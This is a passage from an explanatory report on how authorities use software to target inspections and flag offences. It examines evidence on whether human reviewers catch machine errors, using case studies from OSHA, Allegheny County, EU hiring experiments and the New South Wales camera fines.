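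Dividing violations by visits, as Boston's simple algorithm did, corrects for inspectors visiting some areas more often than others. It would not help if the only southern restaurants they visited were ones that someone had complained about. Half of those might have violations, and the software would overrate the risk in the south. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome is known only for the cases that somebody chose to examine. A restaurant that nobody has inspected has no past violations to average, and the algorithm could not rank some of the restaurants that Boston's inspectors chose because it lacked data.

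Inspection records also depend on the inspector. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) found that in Florida from 2003 to 2010, an inspector new to a restaurant reported 12.7–17.5% more violations than a repeat inspector did on a second visit. A recent change of inspector could therefore move a restaurant up the ranking.

Random inspections provide data that inspectors' earlier choices have not shaped. If the city above sent some inspectors to restaurants chosen at random from both districts, it would find about the same violation rate in each. However, random visits usually find fewer violations than targeted ones. If targeted visits find a serious violation 40% of the time and random ones 20%, making 100 of 1,000 visits random would mean finding about 20 fewer violations. But the city would learn that the true rate was probably between 13% and 29%, and could narrow that range each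 year. Random visits would also give owners with good records a reason to keep their kitchens clean.

Statistical methods can sometimes make up for a lack of randomly selected cases. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used Italian tax data in which officials had chosen every audit. They estimated that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones their algorithm chose would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The estimate depends on how well the method corrects for officials' choices, which is hard to confirm without some random audits.

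In some years, Pakistan assigned tax audits completely at random. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used those audits to estimate how much an audit recovers immediately, how it changes the tax people pay later, and what it costs. They found that choosing audits for the money recovered immediately was worse than choosing them for their long-run effect. An algorithm trained only to find current violations, like the Boston algorithms, could choose inspections poorly for the same reason.

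### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

A US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme provides a rare test of what inspections prevent, as well as what they find. It targeted non-construction workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. OSHA could not inspect them all, so it chose which ones to visit at random. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) describes a plan to compare the results across about 29,000 establishments.

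Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries at a workplace over the next five years, a 9% drop from about 27. Because OSHA chose at random which workplaces to inspect, this is good evidence that inspections prevented injuries beyond the improvement that dangerous workplaces tend to show after a bad year.

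The researchers could also use the same data to ask where inspections would have helped most. An inspection might prevent one of 40 expected injuries at one factory and five of 25 at another. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) argues that OSHA should in theory inspect the second factory, even though the first has the worse record. It also notes that a workplace with a bad record may no longer be dangerous.

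Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where machine learning predicted that an inspection would reduce injuries the most. Inspecting those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have done nearly as well. The choice between these two measures therefore mattered less than having a good prediction of either, much as the simple and complex algorithms performed alike in Boston.

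These are calculations from past data, and no inspectors had to follow the new list. If inspectors had skipped recommended workplaces as often as Boston's inspectors skipped restaurants, the gain would probably have been smaller. The random inspections covered only workplaces that already had high injury rates, so they cannot show how much an inspection would achieve at workplaces with lower rates.

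An agency could also use random visits to test its inspectors' overrides. It could let each inspector strike ten places off her list, then send a colleague to two of them, chosen by lot. The colleague should not know the reason for the visit, since an inspector who expects violations may search harder. This is feasible. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) describes a restaurant trial in Las Vegas and Chicago whose inspectors did not know which visits the software had prompted. If the places struck off turn out cleaner than the software predicted, the inspectors' overrides draw on real knowledge, and the agency should keep allowing them.

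## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Boston's inspectors ignored recommendations that would probably have led them to dirtier kitchens, while staff in Michigan approved fraud findings that the agency later reversed. Experiments can help explain the difference because researchers can tell which of the machine's answers were wrong. People followed bad advice in some experiments and rejected good advice in others. In the best study of real decisions, reviewers corrected many of the machine's errors. None of the people studied were checking flags for a traffic or tax authority, so this research cannot show how often the adjudicators in Perth misread a photograph.

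### Too much trust and too little

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aircraft cockpits, where pilots tended to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output despite information that contradicts it. An official makes a commission error if she approves a fine for phone use when the photo shows a wallet. She can do little about omission errors if she sees only the cases the software flags.

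Other experiments found algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers studied the two effects in different tasks. They mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find, and aversion in forecasting, where even the best prediction is often wrong. This suggests that people who check photographs will accept too many of the machine's results, and that inspectors who use a risk ranking will reject too many, as Boston's apparently did. Many of the later experiments also involved forecasts, so they may understate automation bias among people who check photographs.

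In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) cites a later online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Walter concluded that authorities should rely on human monitors only for uses where they have been shown to prevent harm.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, so the researchers found no automation bias. But the test would not detect people who trust both kinds of adviser too much, and a reviewer who accepts a false flag harms the recipient whether or not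 she would also have believed a colleague.

Their second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype, called selective adherence, was about as strong for human advice as for the algorithm's. It did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to the problem.

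Selective adherence would be hard to see in an authority's usual statistics. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 people in each of two ethnic groups, and a reviewer rejects 90 of the false flags in one group but only 70 in the other. She has rejected 80% of the false flags overall, which may look good, but 30 innocent people in the second group receive a notice, compared with 10 in the first. The authority would notice this difference only if it measured her mistakes separately for each group.

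### Faulty scores on a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each call from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children were to be removed from home or named in another report. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, although a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

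The software sometimes read the wrong data, for example by recording a zero where a family had a history with the agency. Most of the scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the software's introduction, excluding calls on which workers had no choice.

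Workers investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the calls scored too low that reached them, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that call workers had picked out families who needed help.

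The 57% is not the share of errors that workers missed, because a call whose correct score fell just short of the mandatory level might still deserve an investigation, and workers investigated about 45% of all calls anyway. The label may have led them to make some unnecessary visits, but the number cannot be determined from these figures.

The results for overrated calls are more relevant to enforcement, because a false positive overestimates someone's guilt. The evidence that people catch these errors is weaker, since workers treated overrated calls noticeably differently only when the displayed score was in the highest range. People may not catch errors in both directions equally well. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention research on sentencing in Maryland, where judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but follow some mistakenly lenient ones.

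The call workers had two advantages that many enforcement reviewers lack. They heard the caller's account and could open the original records, which still contained the history the software had misread. A reviewer who sees only the photograph the software examined has no second source to consult. The call workers had also made these decisions for years without a score, and a new employee who has always worked with the software might not do as well.

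The workers could also correct a case without knowing that the software was faulty. If a caller described a serious danger, a worker might investigate regardless of the score, which would protect that child but leave the fault in place. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score, but they warn that such a display might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate layer of oversight, in which specialists look for patterns across many cases and can have the system redesigned. A specialist who compared the software's data with the county's records could have found the false zeros without listening to any calls.

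### Discriminatory recommendations in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct software that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they decided how much money to return to a lender. They then trained software to predict who would do well. Finally, they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

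About a third of the professionals chose without software. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" version that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" version that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic software as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

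Even so, the discriminatory software changed who was chosen. Professionals without software favoured women, those with the fair software favoured neither sex, and those with the generic software favoured men. A small influence matters when it always disadvantages the same group. If software changes five choices in every 100, it changes 500 of the 10,000 choices an employer makes.

The professionals followed the generic software more often when it matched their own preferences, which resembles selective adherence. But their preferences influenced their choices just as strongly when they had no software, so they might have made some of the matching choices anyway.

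The payment rule also limits what the experiment shows about reviewers. The generic software predicted performance with about 91–92% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair version, so the professionals had a financial reason to follow it. Officials responsible for catching unlawful decisions have different instructions. But the rule was fairly realistic, because many employers reward results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that summarised the research, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

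### Checking an AI's marking

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied a task closer to validation. In four workshops, people with a background in psychology or computer science checked marks that an AI model had given to students' answers. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

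Participants had better experiences when they worked out where the AI tended to go wrong and looked for those mistakes, or when they focused on borderline cases. Some preferred to check answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. This may keep reviewers motivated, but it could also draw them away from the answers most likely to contain mistakes. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of the work, so the methods they liked did not necessarily find more errors.

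Faas and colleagues draw on a theory by Sterz and others, in which an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Time and fatigue can undermine that control and motivation even when the law grants the power to intervene.

### When review lowers accuracy

A reviewer can catch errors and still make decisions less accurate overall. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination was less accurate in decision tasks but did better in tasks that involved creating something. Working together tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the person and improve it otherwise.

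Arithmetic helps explain this pattern. Suppose a share *p* of the software's flags are correct, and a reviewer rejects a share *w* of the wrong flags and a share *r* of the correct ones. Her work reduces total mistakes only if *w*(1 − *p*) is greater than *rp*. If 90% of the flags are correct, her rejection rate for wrong flags must be more than nine times her rate for correct ones. A reviewer who rejects 40% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones would then fix four mistakes in every 100 flags and make nine new ones. If only 4% of the flags are correct, the same reviewer would fix about 38 mistakes in every 100 flags and make fewer than one.

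However, this calculation treats a wrongful fine and a missed offender as equally bad. If an authority considers one wrongful fine as bad as five missed offenders, the first reviewer's four corrections outweigh her nine new mistakes, because they prevent harm equivalent to 20 missed offenders. Review is then worthwhile even though it makes the system less accurate. Vaccaro's result is therefore a reason not to assume that adding a person will improve any system, but it does not settle whether people should check fines.

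### Rare breaches and common ones

Experiments on visual search, such as looking for a knife in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a target more often when it is rare. After hundreds of harmless bags, a searcher becomes quicker to decide that the next one is harmless too. If the same thing happens in enforcement, reviewers who see mostly false flags are likely to miss real breaches, and those who see mostly correct flags are likely to approve false ones.

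A simplified model shows how large the effect could be. In it, a reviewer judges how incriminating each image looks. Real breaches look more incriminating by two standard deviations on average, but some false flags look worse than some real breaches. The reviewer knows what share of her flags are real and tries to minimise mistakes. If there are 24 false flags for every real one, she should approve an image only if its appearance is more than 24 times as likely for a real breach as for a false flag. If the proportions are reversed, she should approve it unless its appearance is more than 24 times as likely for a false flag.

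| Share of flags that are real breaches | Real breaches she rejects | False flags she approves | Share of notices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 72% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 96% | 0.5% | 72% | 3% |

The rows differ only in the mix of cases, not in the reviewer's eyesight or effort. In the last row, she approves nearly three-quarters of the false flags, but few notices are wrong because the software sends her few false flags. An innocent driver whom the software flags still has only about a one in four chance of escaping the fine through review. In the first row, he is almost sure to escape it, but the reviewer also lets most offenders go.

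For enforcement, this is only a prediction. The model assumes that reviewers adjust perfectly to the odds, which people do not do. An authority can also instruct its staff to judge each image on its own evidence, as fairness to the driver would require. Reviewers might respond less strongly than the model predicts, or more strongly because they are also bored.

If the prediction is right, a single review chain could have both problems. In Victoria, the contractor's staff, who reject most of what they see, would be more likely to overlook a real phone, while the police, who approve most of what they see, would be more likely to accept a wallet as a phone. More precise software would shift the contractor's staff towards the police's error, because they would have more reason to assume that the next flag is correct.

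An authority could test whether the mix of cases affects how well reviewers catch false flags by giving randomly chosen reviewers the same 200 images with known answers, mixed into streams with different shares of real breaches. If reviewers who saw mostly correct flags approved more of the known false ones, the mix of cases would be the likely cause.

### Green's argument against oversight requirements

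Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these requirements can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement about a particular output at the time the software produces it, so his criticism does not extend to auditors or public bodies that examine a whole system.

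Green starts from the premise that government algorithms are often inaccurate or biased, and apply fixed rules where a decision should depend on individual circumstances. Michigan's questionnaire and Australia's income averaging are examples. His argument does not require every system to be this flawed, because it concerns what protects the public from those that are.

Policymakers permit automated systems on condition that a person oversees them. For example, Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if a person meaningfully reviews the result. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that such oversight works. When they did cite research, they usually worried that people would rely too heavily on the software.

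The third premise is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them. If that is true, requiring human review leaves the original faults in place. Green adds that the requirement makes a faulty system look safe and lets agencies and vendors blame the employee who approved the output. He concludes that oversight policies can legitimise systems that governments should not use at all.

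The third premise is the most open to challenge. Allegheny County's call workers departed from faulty scores, and some of Green's 41 documents are about that same software. Reviewers in Victoria and Queensland reject 96% of flags, and French tax officials appear to remove nearly all false swimming pools before writing to owners. These people catch many errors, but their conditions are favourable because they can consult original records or because the software is wrong so often that rejecting its flags is routine.

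Green's article states this premise more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, he writes that evidence suggests people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". If that means people in general, the call workers contradict it. Elsewhere he says that most research finds people cannot do so reliably. That claim still holds despite a few successful cases, because a law that requires a human reviewer without specifying the conditions will cover both the Michigan examiner who followed a decision tree and the call worker who opened the original file.

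The claim about legitimacy has less evidence behind it. Green's survey shows that policies use human oversight to justify algorithms, but not that agencies would have abandoned those algorithms without it. Australia and Michigan both introduced faulty systems without requiring a person to check each case, so governments do not always need that reassurance. A stronger test would examine whether politicians or the public are more willing to accept a system with a known fault when told that a person reviews its output.

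Green proposes a review before an agency adopts an algorithm, rather than leaving decisions to software. The agency would justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the system only if it was approved. Results showing that reviewers catch errors would fit this plan, since an agency could present them as evidence. But the best evidence comes from real cases, which an agency does not have before it starts. It could run the software for a few months without sending notices and have its staff review the flags, much as Western Australia sent cautions before it began issuing fines.

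### What improves reviewers' performance

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment which found that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make a person think before accepting advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. For example, a system can ask a reviewer for her own answer before showing her the machine's, so that she has something to compare it with.

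This method is difficult to apply to enforcement flags, because a reviewer who receives only flagged photographs knows the software's answer before she looks. The authority would have to mix in photographs that the software had cleared and hide which were which. Adding one cleared photograph for every flag would double the work, and adding fewer would increase it less. The authority would also learn something about the offences that the software misses.

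Having more time probably also helps reviewers catch errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure seemed to increase reliance on software, and they think the call workers benefited from having time to inspect the records. Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) reports that Green made a similar point to the Financial Times, describing overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review. Extra time helps only if reviewers have the relevant information, and a photograph does not show whether someone has a medical exemption.

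*Computer Says No* (2021) cites experiments published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and were less prone to automation bias. It suggests that contact with the people affected might have the same effect. Accountability can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the machine, as with the benefits tool Avola, whose users had to justify their decisions only when they departed from its advice. Allegheny County similarly required a supervisor's approval to close calls labelled mandatory, but its workers still closed about a third of them.

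Explanations of the software's reasoning do not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but they followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. For a camera reviewer, a sharper second photograph would probably be more useful than a list of reasons why the software flagged a phone.

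Feedback is promising but less well tested. The hiring and banking professionals said they could not judge the software's performance or their own without learning how their choices turned out. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. Neither the experiment nor the interviews measured whether feedback would have improved their decisions. Feedback could also make decisions worse, because people who repeatedly see an algorithm make the same mistake rely on it less, even where it is usually right. Feedback should therefore include the correct flags that reviewers rejected as well as the wrong ones they approved.

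An authority could give a reviewer that feedback by slipping photographs with known answers into her ordinary work and telling her the results afterwards. If she approved 5 of 100 false flags, the true rate at which she approves them would probably be between about 2% and 11%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The test photographs must be as difficult as real ones, and she must not be able to recognise them as tests.

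Test cases might also counteract the effect of rare breaches by making breaches more common among the flags that staff review. If 400 of 10,000 flags were real breaches, the authority would have to add 2,000 known breaches to raise the share from 4% to 20%, and its staff would have 20% more images to review. It could instead give reviewers short practice sessions with many real breaches, then measure whether they missed fewer breaches when they returned to ordinary flags.

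## Is inspection moving toward full automation? The New South Wales proposal and the wider record

In July 2026 the Australian press reported that Transport for NSW, the transport agency of New South Wales, had proposed removing human reviewers from its phone and seatbelt camera program. Software would examine each photograph and issue any fine itself. The state had apparently not adopted the proposal by December 2026. Elsewhere, software is sending officials more cases than before, but there is much less evidence that authorities are giving up human checks.

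### What Transport for NSW proposed

New South Wales has used cameras to detect phone use since December 2019 and seatbelt offences since July 2024. As in Victoria, people check the software's flags before the state issues a fine. According to WhichCar, the proposal would remove this check and automate the process from photograph to penalty notice. *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines* (Collis, 2026) reported that five months earlier, when asked about the cameras, the agency had stressed that they were AI-assisted and not fully automated.

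The only reason WhichCar gives for the change is to streamline the cameras' operation. Transport for NSW does not appear to have published the proposal, an estimate of the savings, or a test of the software's accuracy without human review.

WhichCar describes the proposal as part of the state's 2026 Road Safety Action Plan, which includes trials of technology to support automated enforcement. The term "automated enforcement" is weak evidence of a plan to remove reviewers, because governments also use it for camera fines that people check. The proposal had not gone before the state government when WhichCar reported it. On 27 October, the NSW Government launched its next plan, which covers 2027 to 2031. *Regional roads, e-bikes and speed cameras targeted* (Edwards, 2026), a summary of that plan, mentions a possible expansion of average-speed cameras to light vehicles but nothing about ending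 human review. The agency may have dropped the idea or may still be working on it separately.

Critics said the change could lead to another Robodebt. A campaign group in Western Australia made the same comparison on 6PR, although people still check the images in that state. The comparison is only partly fair. Reviewers can correct a misread photograph, but Robodebt's averaging rule was wrong whoever applied it. The change is more like Robodebt in the burden it puts on recipients, who would owe money unless they objected.

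### Two counts that cannot cover the same year

The best-known figure in the debate is the 15.5% of seatbelt flags that reviewers rejected. Collis, citing parliamentary data, reports that the software flagged 85,328 potential seatbelt offences in the first year and that the state issued 72,104 fines, so reviewers rejected the other 13,224.

But cameras detected 126,728 of the 132,755 seatbelt offences that led to fines in the financial year 2024–25, according to Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026), which summarises a report by the motoring organisation NRMA. Collis gives a similar total. If every camera fine starts as a flag, the state cannot have issued 126,728 fines from 85,328 flags.

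The smaller count probably covers only July to December 2024. NRMA counted almost 70,000 seatbelt fines from January to July 2025, or about 10,000 a month. Subtracting six months at that rate from the financial-year total leaves about 67,000 camera fines for the second half of 2024, fairly close to 72,104. *Aussies using AI loophole to beat huge fines* (McCowen, 2026) also gives a phone-fine figure for calendar year 2024, so the parliamentary data may have stopped in December. If so, the 15.5% rate covers only the first six months of a new program and may have changed since.

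The phone figure is ambiguous. McCowen writes that the state had to scrap 8,569 phone fines in 2024, about 5.5% of those it issued, because the software had wrongly flagged the drivers. The state may have withdrawn these fines after sending them, in which case reviewers had already approved them, or reviewers may have stopped them beforehand, which would make the figure a rejection rate like the one for seatbelts. Collis had reported three months earlier that the state had released neither kind of figure for phones.

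### Why 15% is not comparable with Victoria's 96%

The New South Wales figure is very close to the rejection rates in the last round of human review in two other states, where Victoria Police reject about one case in seven and Queensland's state reviewers about 17%. Victoria's higher figure, the 96% of flags that led to no fine, covers every human check after the software, so comparing it with the New South Wales figure does not show that the software in New South Wales is far better.

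The published count may therefore leave out an earlier round of checking. Transport for NSW says only that trained staff review the images, not who employs them or how many stages the review has. The offence rates give some reason to suspect an earlier round. According to Young Witness, about one in 1,300 vehicles checked in 2025 had someone breaking the seatbelt law. If reviewers rejected only 15.5% of flags, the software flagged fewer than one vehicle in 1,000 for seatbelts. By comparison, Queensland's software flags 13 of every 1,000 assessments. New South Wales could have set a much higher threshold for flagging, or its published count could start after someone has removed most of the false positives.

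The two explanations lead to very different estimates of what would happen without review. If the 15.5% covers all human checking and applies to the whole of 2024–25, the software flagged about 150,000 possible seatbelt offences and reviewers rejected about 23,200 of them. Without review, those would have become A$423 fines totalling A$9.8 million. If people reject 96% of flags, as in Victoria and Queensland, the software flagged about 3.2 million. Removing every check would then have added around three million fines in a state with 7.5 million registered vehicles, so no agency would do it without changing the software first.

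The savings from dropping reviewers differ just as much. At thirty seconds a flag, reviewing 150,000 flags takes 1,250 hours, less than one full-time job. Phone flags would probably add about the same again. Those hours cost very little compared with the more than A$100 million the cameras brought in in a year. Reviewing 3.2 million flags would take about 26,000 hours. So the agency has a strong financial reason to drop the reviewers only if they reject far more than 15% of what the software flags.

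### What a stricter threshold could do

An agency that removed its reviewers could raise the software's threshold to limit wrong fines. The table uses the lower estimate of 150,000 flags and assumes, generously, that the reviewers were always right. The effects of the two stricter thresholds are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Correct fines | Wrong fines | Share wrong | Offenders no longer fined |
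|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review, same threshold | 126,700 | 23,200 | 15.5% | 0 |
| No review, threshold removes 80% of false flags and 10% of true ones | 114,100 | 4,600 | 3.9% | 12,700 |
| No review, threshold removes 95% of false flags and 30% of true ones | 88,700 | 1,200 | 1.3% | 38,000 |

Under the strictest threshold, the state would let 38,000 offenders go and still fine about 1,200 people wrongly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many wrong fines reviewers let through now, which New South Wales has not published. If more than about 1.3% of the fines they approve are wrong, software with this threshold would issue a smaller share of wrong fines than they do.

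A higher confidence threshold would not help a driver with a medical exemption, or one whose dark seatbelt against a dark shirt the software classifies as missing with high confidence. Automating only the simplest cases, those with no belt at all, would still leave reviewers with most of their work, since Xinhua reports that these made up only 12% of the camera fines and the other 88% were for belts worn incorrectly.

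New South Wales could replace the table's guesses with real figures. Its reviewers have judged the software's flags for years, so if the agency kept the score for each flag, it could calculate how many wrong fines any stricter threshold would have produced. Counting the offences the current software misses would be harder, because the system usually deletes cleared images within an hour.

### More images for people to check

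"More automation" can mean at least three different changes. An authority can keep its human check but send each reviewer more flags. It can move the check from before a notice is issued to after someone objects. Or it can remove human review entirely, even for objections.

Plenty of evidence shows that cameras are producing more work. In March 2026, New South Wales began using its ten transportable cameras to watch traffic in both directions on single-lane roads, which WhichCar's *Reach of mobile phone and seatbelt cameras to double on single-lane roads* says effectively doubled coverage at selected sites. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Road Transport (Safety and Traffic Management) Amendment Bill 2025* extended Canberra's phone cameras to seatbelts. In Tasmania, cameras on one Hobart bridge caught about 700 drivers a week, according to Cyber Daily, compared with 458 in all of 2021–22.

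In a trial in the English West Midlands, two camera trailers flagged nearly as many potential phone offences in 13 days as police there fine drivers for in a year. *Two weeks, 19,000 road offences* (Musa, 2026) reports that the trailers stood outside fire stations in Birmingham and Wolverhampton from 19 to 31 March 2026. The site totals in West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning* add up to 17,225 potential seatbelt offences and 1,920 potential phone offences. Police in the region fine about 2,000 drivers a year for using a phone.

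The mayor, Richard Parker, called the number of people risking lives "frankly shocking". But the authority counted flags, not confirmed offences. People checked a sample of 8,024 images, but the authority's announcement does not give the result. There were about 16,200 real offences if 15.5% of the flags were wrong, and fewer than 800 if 96% were. Nobody received a fine, and the police are still considering how they might use the technology, so the trial does not yet show whether they would keep a human check.

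The number of offences to confirm can fall even when cameras take more photographs. When New South Wales began using cameras to detect phone use, they caught as many as one driver in 400. By 2025 the rate had fallen to about one in 1,200. Registered vehicles increased by only 12% over the same period, so the cameras could check every vehicle as often as before and still find far fewer offenders.

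This improvement makes human review more important, because when fewer drivers offend, a larger share of the software's flags can be wrong even if the software has not got worse. Suppose 1.2 million vehicles pass, and the software correctly flags 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 165 other people. If one driver in 400 is offending, it correctly flags 2,700, and about 6% of its flags are wrong. If one in 1,200 is offending, it correctly flags only 900, and the same 165 mistakes make up about 15% of its flags.

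Each reviewer's workload also depends on staffing, but none of these camera programs has published the number of reviewers over time. *More AI Cameras on the Way as 53,000 Drivers Fined* reported that Western Australia's road safety minister planned to add cameras in stages, partly to make sure the state had enough resources to deal with the fines. He expected the review of existing fines to last until 2027.

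### Moving the check to after an objection

The proposal in New South Wales would be a change of the second kind. *Lawyer warns AI traffic camera errors on the rise* (Varcoe, 2026) reports that drivers across Australia can ask the state roads authority for an internal review before going to court. Nothing in WhichCar's account suggests that the proposal would end these reviews. A person would still look at a disputed photograph, but only after the driver had received the fine and challenged it.

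Few people contest automated decisions. Drivers in Western Australia contested about 6% of their seatbelt fines, and appeals settled about 7% of Michigan's fraud findings. Even if 30% of the 23,200 wrongly fined drivers in New South Wales contested their fines, and all of them won, about 16,200 wrong fines would stand. Pearls and Irritations' *Queensland’s seatbelt fines deserve a Robodebt warning* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that most drivers pay because contesting a fine is slow and expensive, and that the Queensland government then treats payment as an admission of guilt.

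Two cases from New South Wales show how uncertain the outcome of an objection can be. McCowen describes a driver near Byron Bay who received a A$410 fine for using a phone. His lawyer argued that the government's photograph showed he was not touching the phone, which was in a cradle on the steering wheel, and the court dismissed the case. Switzer mentions a woman who failed to overturn her fine, although she insisted that her seatbelt had been correctly placed between her shoulder and collarbone. The agency says staff check every image before a fine goes out, so the Byron Bay case also shows that the present reviewers make mistakes.

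Some authorities have already gone further than New South Wales. Cities around Barcelona fined drivers without an advance check, and Spain's labour inspectorate has had the legal power to issue fines this way since 2022 but had apparently not used it by early 2026. German law has allowed tax offices to issue some assessments entirely by software since 2017, while officials handle the returns that the software selects for examination. Most of those assessments are routine calculations from the taxpayer's own return, so they are poor evidence that governments are ready to let software accuse people of breaking the law. Measuring how much the practice has grown would also require annual figures for the share of returns processed without an official, which the law itself does not provide.

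### No human stage at all

None of these authorities has openly abolished human review of objections, and Capdeferro Villagrasa wants the law to guarantee it.

For a recipient who never objects, though, the second and third changes differ little. If New South Wales dropped its advance check and drivers contested fines at Western Australia's rate, no official would look at about 94% of the fines.

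### Which way are programs moving?

| System | Human check before the notice or finding | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales phone and seatbelt cameras | Yes | The agency proposed ending it in 2026, apparently without a decision so far |
| Victoria, Queensland and Western Australia cameras | Yes | Kept |
| French search for undeclared pools | Yes | Kept as the search expanded to the whole mainland |
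| Spanish labour inspectorate | Apparently yes | Legal power to end it, apparently unused by early 2026 |
| Barcelona low-emission zone, under the 2019 rules | No | A court annulled the ordinance in 2022 |
| Robodebt | No, once the online system began | The government abandoned averaging as the sole basis for debts in 2019 |
| Michigan fraud findings | No, for automatic findings | The agency restored human investigation in 2015 |

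In these examples, authorities have mostly expanded the software's role in finding cases while leaving people to decide whether to accuse someone. Automation has increased, but without a steady move toward removing the human check. Authorities did remove that check from the two large benefit systems, and later reversed both decisions. The New South Wales proposal would depart notably from this pattern, because the state would give up an existing check that has been shown to stop some fines.

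The systems in the table are not a representative sample. Robodebt and Michigan's findings are well documented because they harmed many people and led to lawsuits. A tax office that has sent correct automatic notices for ten years would attract little press coverage and no royal commission. The table may therefore overrepresent failures and authorities that restored human checks after a scandal.

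Press accounts can also get basic facts wrong. BGR's *AI Traffic Cameras Are Watching Your Every Move* says Australian cameras may not require a person to review the footage, which contradicts what Transport for NSW said in February 2026. WhichCar reported in April 2026 that automated enforcement now accounts for most road fines in Australia. Cameras have therefore overtaken roadside police as a source of fines, but people check many of the images before the fines go out.

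A survey that asked agencies whether they use artificial intelligence would have the same weakness, because Victoria and Barcelona would both answer yes. A more useful survey would ask a random sample of agencies, at least twice, what share of their notices an official examines before they go out, how many flags each reviewer handles, and who decides objections. The interviews with 29 inspection departments for the Boston restaurant study came closest, but they were about choosing whom to inspect, not issuing penalties, and one round of interviews cannot show a trend.

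The answer would also depend on whether the survey counted agencies or decisions. Suppose nine agencies each send 10,000 notices a year after a human check, and a tenth sends ten million without one. People would check notices at 90% of the agencies, but about 99% of all notices would go out unchecked.

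## Legal limits and practical safeguards

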